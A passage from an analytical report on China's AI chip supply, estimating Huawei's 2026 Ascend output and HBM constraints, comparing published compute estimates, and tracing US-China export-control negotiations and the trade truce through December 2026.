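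| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | Model of Chinese HBM production |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | Inference from distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

All of these rows are estimates. The peak rates are Huawei's own specifications, and half the units come from a reported plan. The rest depend heavily on assumptions, such as Huawei receiving 80% of the stockpiled memory and 75% of CXMT's HBM. The figure for smuggled memory is based on the published monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold HBM to China. Epoch AI treats their revenue above the normal level as smuggling and converts it into memory at $15 a gigabyte.

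Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's comes from Huawei's plan for the 950PR.

Huawei's revenue forecast provides a rough check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the January prices in the section on memory, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in a little over $12 billion, before counting any 950DT sales. Large customers may pay less than those prices, but a total far above or below 1.5 million chips would still be hard to reconcile with the forecast.

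Huawei's chip count rises by 86% in 2026, but the chips' combined computing power rises by only about 55%, because each 950 converts to fewer H100-equivalents than a 910C. By the same conversion, the 805,000 chips Huawei shipped in 2025 come to about 570,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, compared with 0.6 for Huawei's. Nvidia therefore produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, which puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is 6%.

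Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, all from 910B and 910C chips. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei makes in all of 2026.

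Other Chinese designers add less computing power than their sales suggest, because most of their chips are weaker. ChinaTalk counts an Alibaba T-Head chip as 0.15 H100-equivalents and a Cambricon chip as 0.26. By its figures, Huawei accounts for 78% of the computing power of all Chinese AI chips sold so far. If that share holds for 2026, total Chinese production that year comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

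### What Chinese-made HBM can support

The stockpile that supports the 910C will not last beyond 2026, so Epoch AI also estimates how much Huawei could make using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. This estimate excludes the 910C, the 950PR and the 950DTs with smuggled memory. Huawei could then make 240,000 chips in 2026, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and the gap with Nvidia would widen from 25 times to nearly 200 times.

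If memory limits production, the gap has two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

Usable HBM means memory in finished, working chips. The amount depends on how many wafers Nvidia's and Huawei's suppliers devote to HBM and how much of that memory still works after manufacturing and packaging. The table shows how many times larger Nvidia's amount is than Huawei's.

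| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total arithmetic** | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total bandwidth** | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 the shortage of memory explains most of the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia, Nvidia's output would be only 2.7 times Huawei's. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM with better yields, but Nvidia's output would still be nine times Huawei's even if the two companies had equal memory. Huawei's weaker chips would then matter almost as much as its shortage of memory.

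Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory grows partly because its next chips do much more arithmetic, and partly because Huawei's next design adds more memory than arithmetic. Huawei's 950DT, with 96 gigabytes, provides about 5.3 H100-equivalents per 1,000 gigabytes. The planned 960DT has twice the FP8 rate but three times the memory, so it provides only about 3.5, though the extra memory helps it run large models.

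Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The chips it makes with Chinese HBM have 1.4% of the total bandwidth of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's 2026 chips, so the gap that year comes entirely from Huawei's smaller total memory. Bandwidth is the better guide to how fast the chips can generate replies.

Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output using Chinese-made HBM would rise about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, to just under 1 million. Nvidia's output would rise about fourfold, to nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would grow as a share of Nvidia's, but the absolute gap would widen.

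Epoch AI's assumptions about CXMT's year-end capacity and the five months from wafer to chip together cut its estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. These assumptions are reasonable for a company still installing equipment, but CXMT's output in 2027 will depend heavily on when each new line starts.

The 2028 figure depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI expects the Rubin Ultra to make up most of Nvidia's output that year and assumes it will have 256 gigabytes, though early reports put it at 1 terabyte. If Nvidia used that much and could not get more HBM, it would make about a quarter as many chips, and its lead over Huawei would shrink from 100 times to roughly 25. That is close to the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2026 to 2028, which is a gap of more than 20 times.

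The calculation also assumes that Huawei can get enough logic dies and packaging. If either ran short first, output would be lower.

### A scenario for 2030

Epoch AI has made a much rougher calculation for 2030. It assumes that China's memory makers reach 2 million DRAM wafer starts a month, well above an outside forecast of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 wafers a month, about 18 times the level at the end of 2026. In this scenario, Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030.

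The result is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or about 12% to 18% of what Nvidia might produce in 2028. If Nvidia's output then stopped growing for two years, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

Huawei had not announced the 980's specifications when Epoch AI made this calculation, so the group assumed 16 PFLOPS at FP4 and 384 gigabytes of memory. The September 2026 roadmap gives the same memory but 28 PFLOPS at FP4. The chip's FP8 rate is 7.2 PFLOPS, slightly below the 8 that Epoch AI's assumption implies if FP8 runs at half the FP4 rate. Using the roadmap's figures would therefore lower the total by about a tenth in H100-equivalents, even though the chip would be much better at running models with 4-bit numbers than Epoch AI assumed.

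### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 250,000 to 2 million chips. They include the SemiAnalysis estimate by Patel and colleagues and McGuire's estimate for the Council on Foreign Relations in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Feith cites another, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, in an article for the Hudson Institute.

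| Estimate for 2026 | What it covers | Huawei's output | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All memory | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia |
| Patel and colleagues | Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 chips | – |
| McGuire | Deliberately high case | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia |
| IFP, in Feith | Huawei and all US production | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1% to 2% of the US |

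SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI almost agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. The SemiAnalysis forecast is 300,000 chips and Epoch AI's total is 1.5 million, but nearly all the difference comes from 430,000 chips with stockpiled memory and 750,000 with LPDDR, which only Epoch AI includes. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the logic dies.

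Even in McGuire's high case, where Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power it produces still falls relative to Nvidia's, from 5% to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

IFP's percentage is lower partly because it compares Huawei with the whole American industry. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom ships. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

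In March, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that 1 million of Nvidia's H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that China could make in 2026. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so this implies Chinese output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is between Epoch AI's figures for Huawei alone, which are 120,000 with Chinese HBM and 880,000 with every kind of memory.

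Company targets are less reliable because they may count different things. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for Huawei counted dies, and each chip needs two. 可杨 asked in a headline whether Cambricon could ship more than a million chips in 2027. That would be nearly nine times its 2025 shipments, and it would need memory that Huawei also wants. At 0.26 H100-equivalents each, a million Cambricon chips would add 260,000 H100-equivalents, though the company's newer chips may be faster.

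Chinese official figures and forecasts usually measure installed computing power, not a year's production. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 EFLOPS (788,000 PFLOPS) at FP16 in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC forecast the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s by the end of 2025 and 2.8 million by 2028. But a ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the total at the end of 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100s if it also refers to FP16. That would be about 50% above IDC's forecast for the same date, so it is unclear whether official counts include the same data centres and chips.

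### Imported, smuggled and rented computing power

ChinaTalk's estimate of April 2026 adds up all the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
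| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chinese chips provide about a third of the total. A companion estimate, based on the computing power Chinese labs would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but both methods have wide margins of error. ChinaTalk's count also includes chips that have since burned out.

Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Estimates of smuggling can change with a single court case. After news of an alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

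Trade statistics suggest that smuggling grew in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because China lists where goods were made, Taiwan lists where it first sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. SemiAnalysis estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

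Rented capacity is the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate and the least certain. Much of it is in South-East Asia, where ByteDance uses a large cluster run by the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use this capacity for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. That objection is weak because the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building. A reader of the article suggested that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. This suggests that overseas chips are useful for more than serving customers.

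China's share of the world total also depends on whether an estimate includes rented computing. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about 14% of the 20 million it assumes exist worldwide. Without rented computing, the share falls to about 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production.

In a newer forecast from October 2026, IFP expected Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with about 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled. That leaves about 2.5 million for legal imports and Chinese chips. If legal imports have stayed near ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000, Chinese chips supply about 2 million, or some 44% of the total. Adding this year's estimated 1.1 million to ChinaTalk's earlier count of 904,000 also gives about 2 million.

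IFP forecast 8.8 million for the end of 2027, with about 65% from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The two forecasts are compatible because TrendForce's covers one year's sales inside China, while IFP's covers all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including from chips they bought years ago and chips in Malaysia.

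IFP forecast that rented capacity would grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, assuming earlier trends continued. The American rule of November 2026 makes that unlikely. Existing operators must get a licence by February 2027 or stop supplying Chinese customers above the limit, and Nvidia has reportedly told partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners had to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, and that black-market prices for racks of B300s had reached $2.8 million.

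Chinese companies can still use overseas chips for recommendation systems and rent capacity in American data centres (Stan 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). If these exceptions only kept rented capacity at its 2026 level, and the rest of IFP's forecast held, Chinese companies would have about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. Making up the 1.8 million shortfall would take about twice Huawei's 2026 output.

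## What has Beijing asked for in negotiations over chips?

Beijing has publicly demanded that Washington stop adding technology controls. The only evidence that it also asked for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an August 2025 newspaper report that cited unnamed people. Its clearest success was regaining access to chip design software, which Washington cut off in May 2025 and restored in July in exchange for rare earths. The truce that autumn left older controls on memory and chipmaking machines in place, and neither government announced any easing of them at three summits in 2026. In November 2026, Washington restricted China's access to rented computing power. Beijing threatened to retaliate but continued to allow mineral exports to the United States. The truce runs until 10 January 2027.

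The evidence for China's requests varies in quality. Some requests are official, made publicly by a Chinese ministry. Others are reported, usually by journalists citing anonymous sources. A few are only inferred from what China lacks or how it has acted.

### Before 2025

The United States first restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022. Chinese officials then began asking for the controls to end, and raised the subject often in talks with the Biden administration, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, which was summarising a South China Morning Post article. Former Biden officials recalled that at talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side tied progress on safety to the removal of the controls. As described, both demands covered the controls as a whole, without singling out memory or a particular machine.

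China has also retaliated. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its controls on HBM, the commerce ministry issued an order that bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The order also bans exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials "in principle", and requires stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The timing suggests that Beijing was responding to the American chip controls, but the order did not offer to resume exports in return for memory.

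### Design software for rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong, compact magnets used in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. China dominates rare-earth refining. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Licences came slowly, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to stop production lines within weeks.

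The two governments met in Geneva in May and cut their tariffs for 90 days. American officials thought China had also agreed to allow rare earth exports, and accused it of breaking its word when it did not. Late that month Washington imposed its licence requirement on design software for China. It also restricted exports of aircraft engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese chemical plants buy from the United States.

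On 2 June China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining the Geneva agreement. It cited the halt in software sales and American guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, and demanded that Washington correct these practices. This is the best-documented Chinese request about any input to AI chips, because the ministry made it publicly and named the product.

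Negotiators agreed on a framework in London a week later. On 27 June the ministry said that China would approve export applications that met its legal conditions, and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictions in response. Washington lifted the software restriction at the start of July.

Both sides mostly got back what they had lost a few months earlier. Chinese designers could buy the same software as in April, and American manufacturers could again apply for magnets with some chance of getting them.

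China was probably in the stronger position because its restrictions worked faster. After five weeks, American factories were short of magnets, while most Chinese design teams could still use the software they had installed.

The same negotiations affected finished chips. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to allow them again. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. China's commerce ministry said Washington had made the offer on its own initiative, and urged it to keep removing restrictions. The two accounts differ but could both be true, and neither clearly shows that China asked for the H20.

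### The reported request for memory

The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on 10 August 2025 that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. The tariff truce was due to expire two days later. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington what China wanted, according to Deccan Herald's summary of the story. The White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to questions.

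The Financial Times also reported that negotiators under Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led China's side in the trade talks, had raised the memory controls with their American counterparts. Officials often use conversations with outside experts to test ideas they are not ready to propose, but if He's team raised the controls directly with US negotiators, it was a request to the US government. The summaries in Deccan Herald and Semafor omit this detail, and neither government has confirmed it.

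Beijing reportedly made the request because it was concerned that the controls made it harder for companies such as Huawei to develop their own AI chips. Huawei was then relying on its stockpile of Korean memory, which analysts expected to run out within months.

But the people who spoke to the newspaper may have had their own reasons. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes one as telling the Financial Times that "relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC". A person who holds that view might reveal the request to make it harder to grant. The report could still be true, and its detail about HBM is too specific to look like a guess. But outsiders can't tell from such an account how hard Beijing pushed, what it offered in return, or whether memory was near the top of its list.

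Experts quoted in the report thought Trump might trade the memory controls for a summit with President Xi Jinping. On 11 August the two governments extended the tariff truce by another 90 days but announced no change to the controls. The summit took place in October, and the controls remained.

### The October escalation and the Busan truce

In late September 2025 Washington issued the affiliates rule, which covers firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule the same day and demanded that Washington correct it. The ministry wanted the rule withdrawn, but its statement did not ask Washington to take Huawei or SMIC off the blacklist.

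On 9 October China replied with much wider controls on rare earths, adding five more metals to its licensing system. Foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the goods' value. $90,000 worth of Chinese magnets and other listed materials could therefore bring a $90 million lithography machine under Chinese export law. Officials would individually review applications for rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory with 256 or more layers.

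These controls worked much like the American foreign direct product rules, which China had condemned for years as long-arm jurisdiction. On 10 October, Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on all critical software, both starting on 1 November.

Neither side carried out its main threat. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce of about a year, which the two governments have since extended by two months.

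| Measure suspended | By | First end date | Current end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covering affiliates of listed companies | US | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Higher tariffs on Chinese goods | US | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

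The United States also halved a separate 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl, and each side suspended port fees on the other's ships. China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

The truce left many controls in force. China still could not buy HBM without an American licence, and SMIC could not buy new ASML immersion machines. China kept the licensing system it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths, and its ban on sales to American military users. The White House said that China would issue general licences that would in effect remove its older mineral controls. Chinese officials did not describe the agreement that way, which helps explain why Washington has complained about slow deliveries since.

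Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some. He said they had not discussed Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading chip. Neither government mentioned memory or lithography machines in its published account of the truce. Nobody has reported that Chinese negotiators asked for HBM again in Busan, and if they did, they did not get it.

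### Three summits in 2026

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists what the two governments agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and at their next meeting in September. They set up joint bodies for trade and investment, planned tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods, and promised to communicate better about the risks of AI. Nothing on the list changes the controls on memory, equipment or blacklisted companies.

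Relations worsened again in June, when China put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted government purchases from 46, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026). Beijing could therefore punish individual companies without ending the truce.

On 2 September, before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Lutnick told CNBC that easing export controls would not be a main topic at the summit. He said Trump had offered to sell China some chips, but China had raised various concerns and not bought them, as reported in iNews24's *미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯* (2026). By his account, the United States was the side seeking sales, at least of finished chips.

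Presidents Trump and Xi met on 24 September. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the next day that the two sides had not discussed export controls in their economic talks. The eight points of agreement that the Chinese foreign ministry published on 26 September did not include export controls. *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win* (Kok and Lim, 2026) likewise found no major breakthrough on the chip controls.

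The summit's main result was a two-month extension of the truce, which left tariffs, purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions for later talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was meeting its soybean target but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion in other farm goods. American officials also said rare earth deliveries were falling short.

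China's silence on chip controls was unusual, and 观察者网 reports two explanations for it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, attributed it to growing confidence in China's own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought Beijing was probably satisfied with its industry's progress. He added that both governments faced pressure at home, Washington from advocates of stricter controls and Beijing from advocates of greater self-reliance.

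Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the same month Chinese designers were raising their prices sharply for lack of HBM. Beijing may have expected a request to fail, since Lutnick had already dismissed the subject. It may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to a shortage that Washington could exploit. Both explanations are inferences, and officials could have raised memory privately.

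Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) had reported that observers expected little from it. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to the Chinese account, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. Xi asked that they manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately so that these did not escalate.

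No Chinese request about memory, machines or a named company emerged from the summit between Trump and Xi. The public dispute was about a rule that Washington had issued three days earlier. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump appeared to distinguish between the most sophisticated chips, which China could not have, and less advanced American products, which it could keep buying. It also reports that the first official accounts gave no start date for the tariff cuts.

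### The November rule and Beijing's reply

The rule published on 16 November 2026 limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

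The third part concerns foundries. American rules already presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip subject to export controls unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the US government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer. This could make it harder for Huawei to use shell companies to order dies from TSMC, as it did in 2024.

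Washington presented all this as enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. It also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the trade talks with China.

Beijing's main complaint was that Washington had broken its word. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", in Global Times's translation. The foreign ministry said much the same and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua. Both ministries officially asked the United States to drop the restrictions. Dropping them would relieve a shortage of computing power but would not help Chinese factories make more chips.

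China's suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the ban resume. On 24 November the commerce ministry instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, as did the ordinary licensing requirements.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhou said that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but could still act later. The article says Beijing was also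 showing restraint because Xi wanted stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027 and expected to see Trump again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that officials in Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions inside the Trump administration, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with the president. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have announced the extension several days early to send Trump a message. Trump had just persuaded Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive and favours selling chips to China. There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected, and China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return.

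### The unwritten bargain

Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, has described an informal understanding behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals to the United States. Neither government has published such an agreement.

China's commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus, which The Straits Times interpreted as a reference to the truce. Triolo said that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement. If so, they think the agreement covers more than the suspensions both governments announced. The published deal covered the affiliates rule but not rented computing.

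An unwritten promise is easy to dispute because nobody has defined what counts as a new restriction. American officials can argue that the November rule only closes a gap in old controls, since China could not legally import the chips and was renting them instead. Chinese officials can reply that renting was legal on 18 November and needed a licence on 19 November. Both descriptions are accurate. China's side of the bargain is just as vague, since it can approve export licences but process them slowly. American officials have complained about late magnet shipments without treating the truce as over.

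So far both governments have acted as if the bargain still matters. The new American rule could have covered more, including Chinese use of data centres in the United States. China protested but kept exporting the minerals. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai described this as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce. He said Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

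The bargain offers China's chip industry protection against new losses, but it doesn't relieve existing shortages. Chinese companies can still buy several kinds of bonding and inspection equipment, some older ASML machines, maintenance for machines they already own, and most design software. New controls could cut off any of these. Beijing presumably wants to keep them, though no published request lists them individually.

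The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would bar allies such as Japan and the Netherlands from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers and from servicing machines already in China. The Senate has included it in its version of the annual defence bill, which makes it more likely to become law. Triolo expected China to answer new controls with wider restrictions on rare earths and on the equipment for processing them. That forecast is the closest thing in the public record to a Chinese position on lithography machines. Beijing objects to losing more of them, but no public evidence shows that its negotiators have asked for EUV machines or for SMIC to regain access to new immersion ones.

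### What mineral exports can and cannot win

China's leverage comes from materials that are cheap but hard to replace quickly. The country produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. Gallium is used in radar, power electronics and some communications chips, germanium in infrared lenses and fibre optics, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants.

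The cost of a material is a poor guide to the damage a shortage of it can do. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, each containing $50 worth of magnets and selling for $40,000. Without $50,000 worth of magnets a day, the factory loses $40 million worth of output, 800 times as much. China has the same problem with memory for its AI chips.

The 2025 trade war showed that China's mineral controls can win concessions. Washington restored software sales after China restricted magnets, and suspended the affiliates rule after China announced its October controls. Both US measures were only weeks old at the time. As far as the public record shows, China's mineral controls have never persuaded Washington to remove the 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment or the 2024 controls on HBM.

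Finished chips are a partial exception. In January 2026 Washington opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which it had long blocked. But there is no documented Chinese request for that change, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips. Lutnick told Congress on 22 April that China had not bought any H200s.

China's leverage is limited partly because each cut-off encourages other countries to develop their own supplies. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Germany and Kazakhstan produced it until low prices drove their producers out of the market. New plants take time and money, but the technology is well known. It should therefore be much easier for America to produce gallium than for China to build EUV machines, so the threat to withhold gallium should lose force sooner than Dutch control of EUV.

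Minerals can also reach the United States through other countries. In July 2025 Reuters reported that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had surged after China's ban. China's October 2025 controls on foreign-made goods would have made such routes riskier for rare earths, which may be one reason Washington took the controls so seriously.

Washington can also hurt China, as it did with engine parts and ethane in 2025. China has already used part of its leverage, because its ban on sales to American military users stayed in place throughout the truce. It can therefore no longer threaten to add the most direct pressure on the Pentagon, but it can still restore the wider ban, revive the October controls or slow down licences. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America that the November decision was "an extension of the suspension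 of US-specific restrictions", not the end of China's export controls. The report appears in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### The truce in early December 2026

The truce was still in force on 5 December, and negotiators were trying to extend it beyond 10 January. On 9 November, as both governments formalised the two-month extension from the Washington summit, China had prolonged its suspension of the October rare earth controls (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). That was a week before the American rule on rented computing. The mineral extension of 24 November came a week after the rule, so it is better evidence that China wanted to keep the truce alive despite the rule.

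The two deadlines are now 17 days apart. If the truce ends on 10 January without a replacement, China can revive its rare earth controls immediately, while its separate ban on gallium, germanium and antimony will stay suspended until 27 January unless Beijing ends the suspension sooner. Beijing could therefore threaten to reinstate that ban while talks continued.

On 25 November Washington announced plans for tariffs on countries it accuses of having too much manufacturing capacity, including a 20% tariff on China. People familiar with the plan said it would not raise total tariffs above the levels in existing trade deals. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress, which takes office in January, to press for stricter controls on advanced AI chips.

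In the latest official Chinese request, made on 1 December, the commerce ministry urged the United States to stop introducing unilateral restrictions. It was responding to an American advisory about the risks of doing business in China. In the statement, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), the ministry complained of export controls and sanctions on companies but did not mention memory or chipmaking equipment.

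The table lists each known or likely request with the shortage it would ease. "None documented" means no official statement or press report describes a specific Chinese request.

| Request | Shortage it would relieve | Quality of evidence | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume sales of design software | Software for designers not on the Entity List | Official, June 2025 | Granted in July 2025 |
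| Ease the controls on HBM | Memory for Huawei and other designers | Reported from unnamed people, August 2025 | No easing announced |
| Withdraw the rule on affiliates of listed companies | Foreign parts, tools and software for those affiliates | Official, September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Take Huawei, SMIC or another named chip company off the Entity List | American technology of many kinds | None documented in these talks; inferred from general complaints about sanctions | They remain listed |
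| Allow more lithography machines | Capacity for advanced logic dies and memory | None documented; inferred from China's dependence on ASML | Controls remain, and Congress may tighten them |
| Allow sales of finished AI chips | Computing power | None documented for a specific chip; Washington says it made the offer | H20 and H200 sales possible under licence |
| Introduce no new technology controls | None directly; it protects supplies China still has | Official as a general demand; the bargain over minerals is reported | Strained by the November 2026 rule |
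| Drop the rule on remote access to chips | Rented computing power | Official, November 2026 | In force since 19 November |
| End the chip controls altogether | All of them | Official, repeated since 2022 | Refused |

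## Why does Beijing press for memory while discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips?

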